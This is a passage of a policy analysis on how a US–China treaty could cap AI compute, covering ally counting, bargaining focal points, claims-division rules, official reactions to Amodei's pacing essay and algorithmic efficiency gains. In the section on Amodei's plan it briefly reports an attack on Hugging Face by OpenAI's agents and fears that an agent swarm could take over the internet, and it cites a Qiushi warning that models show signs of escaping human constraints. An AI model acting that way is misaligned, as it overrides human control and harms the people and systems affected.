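Arms negotiators have argued before about whether to count allies' weapons. In the talks on intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s, the Soviet Union insisted on counting British and French missiles with the American ones. In December 1982, the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov offered to cut Soviet missiles in Europe to 162, the combined British and French total, if the United States deployed none of its new missiles there. The United States refused because Britain and France controlled the use of their own weapons and had not authorised anyone to bargain them away. Mikhail Gorbachev later dropped the demand, and the 1987 treaty covered only American and Soviet missiles.

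West Germany was a harder case because it owned 72 shorter-range missiles whose nuclear warheads belonged to the United States. Chancellor Helmut Kohl settled the matter outside the treaty by promising to dismantle the missiles once the two powers had carried out their agreement. Britain or Japan could likewise make its own promise about compute without being counted in an American total.

Washington could repeat its argument from the 1980s, and Egan offers some evidence for it: even close allies are calling for AI compute from outside the United States. But Beijing could answer that Washington's own Diffusion Rule put the United States and 18 partners in a single zone where chips moved without a cap.

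The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe took the other course and gave NATO and the Warsaw Pact equal ceilings. Each group could have 20,000 tanks between the Atlantic and the Urals, and no country could have more than 13,300 of them. The members of each group divided the rest among themselves. Under a similar ceiling of 30 units of compute for each side, America's allies would use 8, and a national limit of two thirds of that ceiling would allow the United States at most 20.

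The Soviet Union used both of the evasions that threaten a compute treaty against the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. Before the treaty was signed, the Soviet army moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, where they did not count. The Soviet Union then claimed that three army divisions now belonged to the navy and were exempt, and it gave way only in June 1991. The Warsaw Pact dissolved a month later. By 1999, three of its former members had joined NATO while the treaty still listed them in the eastern group. An alliance rule for compute would need either a procedure for states that change sides or a list of states that stays fixed even if they do.

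### States that would host the excess

Third states already have a large share of the world's data center capacity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts capacity at the end of 2026 at 56 gigawatts in the United States, over 24 in China and about 31 in all other countries, which is more than a quarter of the total. These figures include ordinary data centers as well as those for AI.

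A territorial cap would push more compute offshore. A financial model by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy suggests where it would go by ranking countries on how attractive they are to data center developers. In the model, how quickly a site can start running matters more than electricity prices or taxes. The United States and the United Arab Emirates rank highest, but if American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. A cap would deter developers much more than a year's delay. Malaysia is also a likely destination, since American and Chinese technology companies are investing billions in data centers there, according to Satariano and Wu's *O país improvável que virou um polo da corrida global da IA* (2026).

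One remedy is to count a site against every treaty party that owns or uses it. The Johor cluster would then count against both the American and Chinese caps, and neither country could escape its limit by changing the name on a lease. But some chips would count twice, which would discourage the two countries from renting to each other even when inspectors could easily monitor the arrangement.

That would not cover compute that a host owns and uses itself. The two powers could set caps for third states, as the Diffusion Rule did, or supply chips only to countries that admit inspectors and report their tenants. Tan expects host governments to resent such demands, which drive away customers and extend American authority into their territory, and warns that they could turn to Chinese chips instead. This threat is weak for now because China has few chips to spare, and a treaty would weaken it further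 because both suppliers would apply the same conditions.

If the powers left host states out, a neutral state could decide the balance. Suppose the Emirates controlled 20 units of their own, on top of the 100 in the example. Lending those units to the United States would raise its lead over China, counted by user, from 8.2:1 to 10.2:1, while lending them to China would cut the lead to 2.7:1.

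## Equal or proportional: focal points and fairness norms

Once the two governments had settled whose compute counts, they would still have to agree on a number, and many numbers could leave both better off than having no treaty. Suppose the leading power would accept any cap above 40 units in return for limits on its rival. It could hold out for 70, but the rival may know that it would take 60 rather than have no treaty. The same problem arises at 60 and at every other figure that both would accept. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, argues that bargainers resolve this problem by converging on an outcome that stands out, because each expects the other to expect it. He calls this outcome a focal point.

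In one of his informal experiments, people had to claim a share of $100 without talking to their partner. Both would get what they claimed if the two claims totaled $100 or less, and otherwise both would get nothing. Out of 40 people, 36 claimed exactly $50.

Schelling thinks focal points also matter when people can talk. A negotiator who retreats from 60 percent to 50 can hold firm there, but one who retreats to 49 looks likely to keep going. Round numbers and the status quo attract agreement for the same reason. Governments considered many formulas for financing UNRRA, a relief agency of the 1940s, and settled on 1 percent of each country's gross national product. The naval ratio of 5 to 5 to 3 was similarly simple.

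Compute limits have at least three focal points. Two powers holding 90 and 10 units could accept equal totals, such as 30 each, freeze their current holdings, or make equal percentage cuts, such as halving to 45 and 5. Of these, only equal totals favour the lagging power, because the other two keep the ratio at 9 to 1. A headroom cap of 30 units for the lagging power is not a focal point, because nothing distinguishes 30 from 28 or 35. Negotiators could make it easier to defend by describing it as a third of the leader's cap.

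### When focal points compete

Another of Schelling's experiments suggests when people choose a proportional split over an equal one. Two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to divide a tax bill of $25 without communicating. Of the 16 people he asked, 12 chose shares of $10 and $15, in proportion to income. When he added details such as family size and spending habits, most people switched to an equal split. The proportional answer had depended on income being the one figure that stood out, and it no longer did among the extra details.

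Governments choosing compute limits have plenty of extra data. Published estimates of the American advantage range from just over 2 to 1 to 12 to 1, and the attribution rule can move the ratio further. If governments react as Schelling's subjects did, a delegation that wants equal totals gains by disputing the chip count, while one that wants to keep its share gains by getting a count accepted early. Schelling observes that much of a negotiator's skill goes into such preparations, including the choice of which statistics to present. For example, the United States would get the larger share if limits were proportional to economic output at market exchange rates, but China would if output were adjusted for purchasing power.

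People who face two focal points may choose different ones and end up with nothing. *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) describes a card game in which two players could win £10 only by pooling four aces. They then claimed shares of the money without communicating, and neither was paid if the claims exceeded £10. When one player held three aces and the other held one, both an equal split and a split of £7.50 to £2.50 seemed natural. Among the players with one ace, 48 percent claimed £5 and 33 percent claimed £2.50. Among those with three, 52 percent claimed £5, 12 percent claimed £7.50, and 24 percent claimed £6, a compromise that fails against a partner who claims £5.

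### Sixty units for claims of 90 and 10

Economists have written extensively about how to divide an amount that is too small to meet everyone's claims, as when a bankrupt firm cannot pay its creditors in full. *The exclusion dilation operator for bilateral claims problems* (Calo-Blanco, 2026) sets out the standard rules for two claimants. To apply them to compute, suppose that a treaty permits 60 units in total and that each power claims what it holds. The claims add up to 100, so the two powers have to give up 40 units between them.

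| Rule | How it works | Leading power (claims 90) | Lagging power (claims 10) | Closest treaty formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | each gets 60 percent of its claim | 54 | 6 | fixed ratio of 9 to 1 |
| Equal awards | both get the same amount, but neither gets more than its claim | 50 | 10 | parity ceiling of 50, before the lagging power grows |
| Equal losses | both lose the same amount, but neither falls below zero | 60 | 0 | none |
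| Contested garment | each concedes what it does not claim, and they halve the rest | 55 | 5 | fixed ratio of 11 to 1 |
| Equal split | both get half, whatever they claim | 30 | 30 | parity ceiling of 30 |

A freeze corresponds to a total of 100 units, at which the first four rules all give 90 and 10.

The contested garment rule comes from a case in the Talmud in which two people hold the same garment, and one claims all of it while the other claims half. The second person concedes half of the garment, so they split only the other half equally, and the first person gets three quarters. In the compute example, the lagging power claims 10 of the 60 units, so it concedes 50. The leading power claims more than 60 and concedes nothing. They split the 10 units that both claim equally, which gives the leading power 55 and the lagging power 5.

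The equal-losses rule leaves the lagging power with nothing, though it may sound fair. If each side had to scrap the same number of chips, the lagging power would run out after 10 units, when the leading power would still have 80. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (2026) notes that equal losses favours large claimants, while equal awards, which it traces to the medieval scholar Maimonides, protects small ones. A Chinese delegation that had to choose among the first four rules would pick equal awards, because the United States would then make the whole cut.

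It would have a better reason to reject the claims. In this literature no claimant may receive more than it asks for, so a state that claims 10 units can never get 11. The equal split breaks that condition by giving the lagging power three times its claim. Beijing could instead claim what it plans to build, or as much as its rival has. The results would change as follows, with the leading power's share first:

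| Rule | Claims of 90 and 10 | Claims of 90 and 30 | Claims of 90 and 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 54 and 6 | 45 and 15 | 30 and 30 |
| Equal awards | 50 and 10 | 30 and 30 | 30 and 30 |
| Equal losses | 60 and 0 | 60 and 0 | 30 and 30 |
| Contested garment | 55 and 5 | 45 and 15 | 30 and 30 |

If both sides can claim 90, all four rules produce parity. The choice of rule therefore matters less than the basis for each state's claim, and current holdings are only one possible basis.

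Washington could inflate its claim too. If it counted planned data centers and asked for 180 units, the proportional rule would raise its share from 54 to 56.8. The contested garment rule would still give it 55, because a claim to more than the 60 available units counts the same as a claim to all 60.

Past treatment can also affect a claim. *Historical claims problems* (Gonçalves-Dosantos, Martínez and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding each claimant's past shortfalls to its present claim, applying a standard rule, and then capping each award at the present claim. Suppose Beijing argued that export controls had denied it 10 units. Its adjusted claim would be 20, and the proportional rule would award it 10.9 units, which the cap would reduce to 10. Washington would get 50 and Beijing 10, the same as under equal awards. Washington would presumably reply that no state is obliged to supply a rival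 with chips.

### Bargaining in the laboratory

Experiments since Schelling's have found that focal points weaken when players want different outcomes. In 2008, Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich asked pairs of people to choose X or Y without communicating and paid them only if they matched. When both players would earn $5 from either match, 76 percent chose X, the more prominent label, so two players picked at random would match 64 percent of the time.

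The researchers then paid one player $5.10 and the other $5 for matching, with X favouring one player and Y the other. The expected rate of matching fell to 38 percent, worse than tossing coins. It was 46 percent when the larger payment was $6 and 47 percent when it was $10. According to Isoni and colleagues' review, players often gave way to each other when the payments differed by only ten cents, while most held out for the option they preferred when the difference was larger. Both led to mismatches. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) varied the stakes from a tenth of the original payments to three times the original, and found no improvement in matching when payoffs were unequal.

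Focal points worked better when the game looked like real bargaining. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013), in *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems*, showed each pair a grid with a base for each player and discs worth different sums of money. Both players claimed discs at the same time, and if they claimed the same disc, neither earned anything. In some games each disc lay nearer to one player's base, which suggested that each should take the closer one. In others the discs were equally far from both bases. The table gives the share of the available money that players could expect to earn in the two-disc games:

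| Values of the two discs | One disc nearer each player | Both discs equally far |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 84.4% | 46.7% |
| £6 and £5 | 64.8% | 48.6% |
| £8 and £3 | 51.4% | 45.7% |
| £10 and £1 | 36.9% | 35.0% |

Distance helped a great deal when the discs had equal values but hardly at all when the values differed by 10 to 1, which is close to the ratio between the two powers' compute. Players who stood to get £1 often claimed the £10 disc anyway. A lagging power may likewise be unwilling to accept a tenth of the total, even if that division stands out.

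Communication helps players agree and makes equality more attractive. In *Efficiency, Equality, and Labeling* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2014), pairs had 90 seconds to make and change claims that both could see. They rarely left any money unclaimed, and they tended to choose the least unequal of the divisions that used all of it. The positions of the discs mattered mainly when no equal division was possible, in which case they often determined who got more.

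Neither player in these games had done anything to deserve a larger share. In *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining with Infeasible Claims*, Gächter and Riedl (2003) had players earn unequal claims. They paired 90 students in Vienna and gave them a general knowledge quiz. The better performer in each pair earned a claim to 1,660 points and the other a claim to 830. The researchers then cut the total from 2,490 points to 2,050, which was too little to meet both claims. Each pair had 15 minutes to divide the smaller total over a computer network, and would get nothing if they failed to agree.

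Before bargaining, each student said privately what a neutral arbitrator would consider fair. The winners thought they should get 64 percent on average. The losers, who could have argued for half, thought the winners should get 61.6 percent. In the actual agreements, the winners received 60.5 percent on average. The most common deal was two thirds to one third, in proportion to the claims, and only 11 percent split the points equally.

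Equal awards would have given the winner 59.5 percent, the proportional rule 66.7 percent, and both equal losses and the contested garment rule 70.2 percent. The average deal was closest to equal awards, but this may only reflect a mix of pairs who divided the points in proportion to their claims and pairs who moved towards an equal split.

Seven of the pairs reached no agreement. Among the pairs that agreed, those with incompatible views of fairness took 737 seconds on average, compared with 435 for the rest. In a second version with 22 pairs, students gave their views before they knew who had won the quiz. Winners and losers gave almost identical answers, but these no longer predicted how they bargained. Two governments might likewise endorse a principle in the abstract and ignore it once they had worked out their own shares.

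### From students to governments

These experiments differ from a compute negotiation most in what happens when the parties fail to agree. The students got nothing, whereas the leading power would keep its 90 units and could go on building. It therefore has less reason than a student to accept an equal split, so equality probably appeals less to Washington than the experiments suggest.

The Vienna students also accepted the quiz as a fair way to earn a claim. China's smaller stock of compute results partly from American export controls, so Beijing is unlikely to feel the obligation that the losing students felt. The students' claims differed only by a factor of two, which is too small a gap to infer how people would treat claims of 9 to 1.

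Some differences favour agreement. Governments decide in groups, and Isoni and colleagues' review describes an experiment in which teams of two chose the focal option more often than individuals did, especially when the difference in payoffs was small. Governments can also divide a negotiation into separate agreements. *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games* (2025) tested this with 100 people, using a version of the grid game that cancelled only the discs both players claimed. A selfish player could do no better than to claim every disc, yet in most of the 24 games fewer than half the players did so. Similarly, a treaty could keep an agreed limit on training runs in force while the two sides still argued about chip stocks.

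Focal points may also differ between countries. The review reports that Indian participants followed a label pointing to an unequal outcome more often than Americans did, while Americans responded more strongly when the label pointed to an equal one. An American delegation cannot assume that Chinese negotiators will find the same outcome obvious.

### Past use or population

In climate negotiations, governments have argued for decades about whether past use or population entitles a country to a larger share of emissions. Calo-Blanco lists carbon dioxide quotas among the applications of the division rules. Quotas based on past emissions let the countries that have polluted most continue to do so, while equal quotas per person give populous countries more.

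The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 based rich countries' limits on their past emissions. It limited the European Union to 92 percent of its 1990 level, the United States to 93 percent and Japan to 94 percent. These cuts were nearly equal, but Australia bargained for a limit of 108 percent and Iceland for 110. Developing countries had no limits. India and others had argued for equal emission rights per person. A British group, the Global Commons Institute, proposed a compromise called contraction and convergence, in which national quotas would start near current emissions and move to equal amounts per person by an agreed date.

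Governments adopted neither principle for the whole world. The US Senate voted 95 to 0 in 1997 against any treaty that bound rich countries without also binding developing ones, and the United States never ratified Kyoto. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target. This let governments sign without agreeing on how much each was entitled to emit, but the targets did not have to add up to any particular total. Compute caps would have the same weakness if each side chose its own.

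A per-person rule would reverse the result for compute. China has about 1.4 billion people and the United States about 340 million, a ratio of roughly four to one. Out of 60 permitted units, China would get 48 and the United States 12. The United States, as the leading power, would have to give up 87 percent of its 90 units, while China could expand its stock almost fivefold. If those 90 units stand for 15 million H100-equivalents, the United States now has one for every 23 people and China has one for every 840.

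Population is a sensible basis for allocating compute for some uses. If AI systems give medical advice or teach children, a country with four times as many people needs about four times as many chips to offer the same service. But population is a poor basis for allocating compute for weapons or AI research, because 48 units devoted to either are no less threatening when they belong to a populous state. Washington would also worry about the precedent, because India has slightly more people than China and could claim as much compute if it joined the treaty on the same terms.

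Past use and population could each count for part of the quota. The table divides 60 units by current holdings and by population, treating the population ratio as exactly four to one, and varies the weight given to each:

| Weight on population | Leading power | Lagging power |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 6 |
| One quarter | 43.5 | 16.5 |
| One half | 33 | 27 |
| Three quarters | 22.5 | 37.5 |
| All | 12 | 48 |

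Giving past use and population equal weight leads to caps of 33 and 27, which are close enough that negotiators might round both to 30. If they instead adopted contraction and convergence, moving the basis for the caps steadily from holdings to population over ten years, the caps would be equal after a little under six years. After that, the United States would have the smaller cap.

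## What Washington and Beijing say they would accept

Neither government has proposed a cap on compute, whether based on population, current holdings or anything else. Most of what they have said about slowing AI dates from September 2026, when both responded to an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Beijing read the essay as a guide to American aims, although Amodei does not speak for the American government.

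### Amodei's plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei argues that AI companies must improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. Since about the summer, AI systems had been helping to build their successors, which sped up progress drastically. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had also convinced him that a more capable swarm might take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger. Companies would keep training models during that time.

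His plan has three steps. First, companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, which Anthropic committed to doing immediately. Then companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, their governments try to reach an agreement with China.

The American lead limits the second step. Radio France Internationale (2026), which published much of the essay in Chinese, reports Amodei's warning that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will overtake them. The time they have is easy to calculate:

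months until China catches up = American lead in months ÷ (Chinese pace − American pace)

新浪网's *Anthropic CEO 万字长文* (2026) puts the best American models 4 to 10 months ahead of the best Chinese ones. If American companies worked at half their present speed and Chinese companies did not slow down, China would catch up in 8 to 20 months. By then the Americans would have delayed their own progress by 4 to 10 months, the length of their lead. Any other reduced speed would give the same total delay. That delay is shorter than the year or two that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants, so he needs either a longer lead or China's cooperation. If Chinese companies slowed to three quarters of their present speed, the Americans could stay at half speed for twice as long before China caught up.

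To lengthen the lead, Amodei asks Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He also wants action against chip smuggling, the remote use of data centers abroad, distillation and the theft of model weights. He expects these measures to widen the lead significantly over the next three to five years. In January he had already compared chip sales to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026).

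Amodei describes four levels of agreement with China, in order of difficulty:

| Level | What both sides would accept | Amodei's view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a ban on plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons | very possible |
| 2 | tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before a model's release | feasible, but secret military models would be hard to detect |
| 3 | a speed limit on AI systems improving their successors | hard, but not impossible |
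| 4 | a general slowdown or pause | unlikely soon, because cheating would pay too well |

He compares the third level to the SALT talks, which limited the damage that missiles could do while letting each side keep its deterrent. He thinks slowing self-improvement from extremely fast to somewhat fast would give up little strategic advantage and could make AI much safer. He gives no figure for the speed limit and does not propose a cap on either country's chips. Larsen and Dean's proposed limit on research compute would be one way to quantify such a speed limit.

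The comparison with SALT fits only partly. SALT I let the Soviet Union keep more launchers than the United States, whereas Amodei wants any deal to preserve the lead of the United States and its allies, at least in the short term. He also insists that either verification be extremely reliable or the deal be so narrow that cheating would not threaten a country's survival. He expects China to fear being cheated too.

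In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) still supports coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He calls a pause infeasible and undesirable.

### Washington wants to stay ahead

On 10 September, before the essay appeared, President Trump said he was not concerned that AI could cause human extinction, Radio France Internationale reports. He said he worried about failing to win in AI, and put the American lead over China at about a year. On 13 September he rejected a slowdown, saying that whoever wins in AI wins overall, according to the Shanghai news site Guancha (2026).

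Other leading Republicans applied the same test. Qi cites Reuters reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted laboratories held accountable for what they create but thought it important to stay ahead. Bessent's position is compatible with domestic safety rules. By November the White House had issued an Accord on Super Intelligence, in which, Amodei writes, it advocated industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Washington therefore seems willing to let outsiders examine American laboratories, as long as the country keeps its lead.

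The administration has been more flexible about chips than Amodei. In August 2025 the risk consultancy RANE (2025) described a freeze on new export controls and recalled that the Commerce Department had delayed further restrictions on Huawei in Trump's first term to protect trade talks. RANE expected that Trump's willingness to ease controls would encourage China to ask for more, especially on AI hardware. *A Strategy of Extraction*, from Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, accuses the administration of "auctioning access to the highest bidder". Policy had hardened by November 2026, with the new limits on renting chips abroad, but this record suggests that Trump, unlike Amodei, might trade chip access for something he wanted.

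### Beijing objects to containment

Stan reports that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". The foreign ministry was milder. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said on 14 September that all parties should promote open and inclusive AI development, and that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would hamper global governance. In their published remarks, neither ministry proposed or ruled out a limit that applies equally to both countries.

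State media were blunter. A Global Times editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). The Global Times also asked Chinese experts to comment. Xiang Ligang, who follows technology policy, saw a contradiction in Amodei accepting that pacing will eventually need China's cooperation while openly seeking to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, doubted that any company would slow down, since each wants the others to slow down while it continues.

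Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Global Times, accepts that Amodei is sincere about the danger, but his commentary *胡锡进：阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼* (2026) calls Amodei's plan to slow frontier AI a cage for Chinese AI. Hu argues that China has far less compute but that its models are only three to six months behind, and that its cheap models are spreading through the economy. In his view, a slowdown combined with tighter chip controls would protect expensive American models from this competition. The commentary outlet Gongfu Caijing (2026) makes a similar complaint, paraphrasing Amodei as willing to slow down only once he has left China far behind.

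Li Yuhua (2026), in an essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu, compares a joint slowdown to the "Hongmen banquet", a feast in 206 BC at which the host's adviser planned to have the guest killed. In Li's view, China could either join and accept rules modelled on American industry standards or refuse and be blamed for endangering the world. Li suspects that model testing, compute monitoring and outside verification would all make it harder for China to catch up. Li is similarly suspicious of the SALT comparison, taking it to mean that the United States can accept slowing down a little as long as China does not close the gap.

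Another reason arms control with Moscow is an awkward precedent in Beijing is that the Soviet Union later collapsed. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) recounts a conversation with a Chinese counterpart about how long the two Cold War powers took to build nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." An American negotiator who cites SALT as a model of stability may therefore remind Chinese officials of that collapse.

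Beijing may take the danger seriously despite the hostility to Amodei's plan. In November, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Because the party controls the journal, the warning is better evidence of official concern than a remark by an individual academic, though it does not commit China to any limit. Together with the ministries' replies, it suggests that Beijing might consider a limit on dangerous AI if the limit did not also hold China at its current rank.

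### Threatening trade to get a deal

Goldstein and Salib expect China to refuse permanent second place, so they want Washington to be prepared to threaten "throttling", or severe restrictions on trade, to bring about a mutual deal. Without that threat, China can stay out of the treaty and keep trading.

A simple condition shows what such a threat has to achieve. Beijing gains by signing if

probability that Washington carries out the threat × cost of the restrictions to China > cost of the treaty to China

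Suppose the restrictions would do China 30 units of harm and a treaty that kept it in second place would do 20. Beijing would sign only if it thought the chance of Washington imposing the restrictions was above two in three. If a more generous cap reduced the treaty's harm to 5, Beijing would sign if it thought the chance was above one in six. Better terms therefore make the threat more effective, and a threat in support of a freeze would have to be extremely credible.

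China's ability to retaliate makes Washington's threat less credible. *The Window Before the Workarounds*, from China Focus at the University of California San Diego, says China controls roughly 70 percent of the world's supply of rare earths, metals needed for strong magnets, and restricted their export in 2025. Some large American chipmakers have earned more revenue in China than at home. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* adds that China has reduced its dependence on the American market since the first Trump administration's trade deal and has already held back shipments of minerals and magnets. Chinese leaders thus have reason to expect Washington to hesitate, and recent American freezes on export controls would strengthen that expectation.

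Trade threats also weaken with time. China Focus describes how supply chains absorbed earlier tariffs and rerouted goods around them. A threat might get Beijing to sign a treaty, but both sides would have to keep complying for years. In that time, Chinese exporters could find other customers, and American manufacturers could find other sources of rare earths. New rare earth sources would help Washington, so the balance could move either way.

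Despite these difficulties, the threat still has some force, because a trade war would be costly for China too and, according to ChinaFile, Beijing shares Washington's interest in a more stable relationship. The threat might persuade Beijing to accept a mutual deal that it already found nearly tolerable, but probably not a treaty that kept China in second place.

Chips would add little to the threat if Washington followed Amodei's advice and stopped selling them anyway, because it would already be withholding them. Amodei argues that tighter controls would still give democracies more bargaining power. They could in one respect, because a treaty that stopped the gap from widening would appeal more to China as it fell further behind. But "holding the line" rules out offering to lift the controls, which Washington could otherwise use as an incentive.

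### The case against any cap

Leavy (2026) sides with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, arguing that slowing down would help America's main rival. This is a good objection to a one-sided slowdown that lasts longer than the American lead. A mutual cap would restrain China as well, although under a freeze the leading power would give up far more growth. Whether that is too much to give up depends on how dangerous one thinks uncontrolled AI is, and Trump and Amodei disagree about that.

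The Council on Foreign Relations doubts that China would accept real constraints, and Beijing's statements support that doubt for a freeze or a 9 to 1 ratio. The doubt applies much less to a parity ceiling or a headroom formula, because either would let China keep expanding its compute. But the more room a formula gives China, the harder it is for Washington to accept. The Council's argument is therefore strongest as a claim that no formula suits both governments, and both governments' public statements so far support that claim.

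R Street Institute bases its case on the risk of cheating and the lack of an AI equivalent of naval tonnage. Total processing performance is a workable unit, but cheating is harder to address. Amodei's answer is to accept only agreements that can be verified very reliably or whose violation a country could survive. A cap on large, visible data centers could come closer to meeting that standard than a promise to halt research.

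Others want the companies to act alone. David Sacks, who used to run AI policy in the White House and now co-chairs the president's science advisory council, says that if OpenAI and Anthropic think their unreleased models are dangerous, they can simply slow down. Li Yuhua reports that he accuses them of wanting relief from antitrust law so that they can form a cartel. Companies could do more by themselves, as Anthropic has by letting evaluators in. But Sacks's advice does not address the problem a joint limit is meant to solve, which is that a company that stops alone falls behind its competitors.

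Critics quoted by the Chinese news site Sina (新浪网) complain that Amodei's plan has no dates, no definition of "slow enough" and no method of verification. They are right about the part of the plan that involves China, and a compute cap would need all three. In response to more general doubts about trust, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that a deal requires mutual self-interest rather than trust. It also warns that important groups may not engage with pacing until at least one of the governments treats it as a possibility.

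### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May, though trade, Taiwan and Iran got more attention. The Center for American Progress urged the American side to bring up pacing at an AI dialogue planned for September. Xi made a state visit to the United States that month, and the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

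The year's talks produced a government dialogue on AI, a channel for incidents and an understanding about AI in military decisions. That understanding builds on a November 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

None of these measures limits compute or requires either side to reveal how many chips it has, and both sides give up little by accepting them. A hotline lets one government explain that a runaway system was an accident before the other mistakes it for an attack, and it works equally well whether the two have equal compute or one has nine times as much. The two governments have so far agreed on matters where their relative strength is irrelevant.

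### Ranking the formulas

This ranking is inferred, since neither government has commented on these formulas. It assumes that Washington wants above all to stay ahead and keep building, and that Beijing wants above all to avoid a permanent lower rank. It also assumes each would prefer limits that leave its own industry free. The leading power holds 90 units of compute and the lagging power holds 10. A rank of 1 marks the most attractive option.

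| Option | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 1 | 6 |
| Ratio of 9 to 1, with rising totals | 2 | 7 |
| Capability threshold above both sides' best models | 3 | 3 |
| Freeze at 90 and 10 | 4 | 8 |
| Headroom, 90 and 30 | 5 | 5 |
| Ratio of 5 to 3, 90 and 54 | 6 | 4 |
| Parity ceiling of 90 | 7 | 2 |
| Parity ceiling of 30 | 8 | 1 |

The top and bottom rankings in each column are the most reliable. No treaty ranks first for Washington because Trump and Johnson have rejected a slowdown outright. A ceiling of 30 ranks last because the United States would have to scrap most of its chips to become China's equal. The freeze and the 9 to 1 ratio rank low for Beijing because it has complained about containment, though it might still prefer either to no treaty if it expected to fall much further behind.

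It is less certain that either government would accept the middle options, particularly the capability threshold. The threshold would appeal to Washington because it requires no limit on chips, and the administration has already restricted one model because of what it could do. But the two countries would end up with equally good models, and a president who measures the lead in months might object to that more than to a freeze on chips. Beijing would get the same rule as Washington, but would have to let foreign testers examine its best systems.

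In this ranking, Washington prefers no treaty to every formula, so no formula is better for both sides than no treaty. That could change if a serious accident, or evidence that China was catching up, made an unlimited race look worse to American leaders. If no treaty fell one place at a time in Washington's ranking, Washington would first accept the 9 to 1 ratio, which Beijing would refuse. Next would come the capability threshold, the first formula that both sides would prefer to no treaty. Washington would then accept a freeze, which Beijing would refuse, and finally headroom, the second formula that both would prefer to no treaty.

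Beijing would probably like equal limits on training runs, as in MIRI's draft, about as much as the capability threshold, because both countries would face the same limit and keep their chips. Washington would like equal limits less if they were as low as MIRI's.

### Export controls after a deal

Whether American export controls could continue under an agreement depends on the formula. Under a freeze, China could import chips only to replace old ones, so Washington could keep a licensing system and approve replacements. A capability threshold does not require chip sales either. Beijing would still object to signing a safety agreement with a government that was restricting its chip supply, and the replies to Amodei show that it would readily describe the agreement and the export controls as a single policy.

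Headroom could not work under the current export controls unless Chinese factories expanded very quickly. The gap of 20 units between China's holdings and a cap of 30 represents about 3.3 million H100-equivalents, nearly four times the number of chips Washington had approved for China by May 2026. Few of the approved chips were delivered.

Washington could, however, use its existing export controls to enforce the treaty. The same officials, working from the same customs records, could license chip sales up to China's cap and refuse them beyond it. Washington could also keep its restrictions on chip-making machines, so that China could not quickly replace American supplies if it left the treaty. Amodei would object to the chip sales, and Beijing would object to the machine restrictions because they would leave China dependent on the United States for the compute the treaty allowed.

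## How each formula holds up as chips multiply and algorithms improve

If Washington and Beijing did agree on a cap, it would start to loosen at once, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same chips. Analysts measure this with effective compute, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better software:

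E = A × C

C is physical compute in FLOP, and A is algorithmic efficiency, set to 1 on the day the treaty begins. Suppose A triples every year. After two years, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft, would match one trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the start. To keep the best legal model from improving, the two governments would have to cut the limit by then to about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, a ninth of the original.

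Limits on national stocks loosen in the same way. Under a freeze at 90 and 10 units, the lagging power could train as much with its 10 units after two years as the leading power could with 90 at the start. The leading power's 90 units would by then be equivalent to 810 at the start, so the ratio would still be 9 to 1. A freeze can therefore keep the leading power ahead while both sides move towards the systems they wanted to prevent.

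### How fast efficiency rises

The threefold rate that MIRI uses comes from a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two similar figures, Dario Amodei's 2025 guess of fourfold and another estimate of threefold. Newer estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the rate at about sixfold, or ninefold among the models with the most efficient algorithms. Ho, who also wrote the Epoch AI essay, now guesses tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate.

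| Yearly gain in efficiency | What 10^24 FLOP is worth after two years | Limit that would hold capability constant |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
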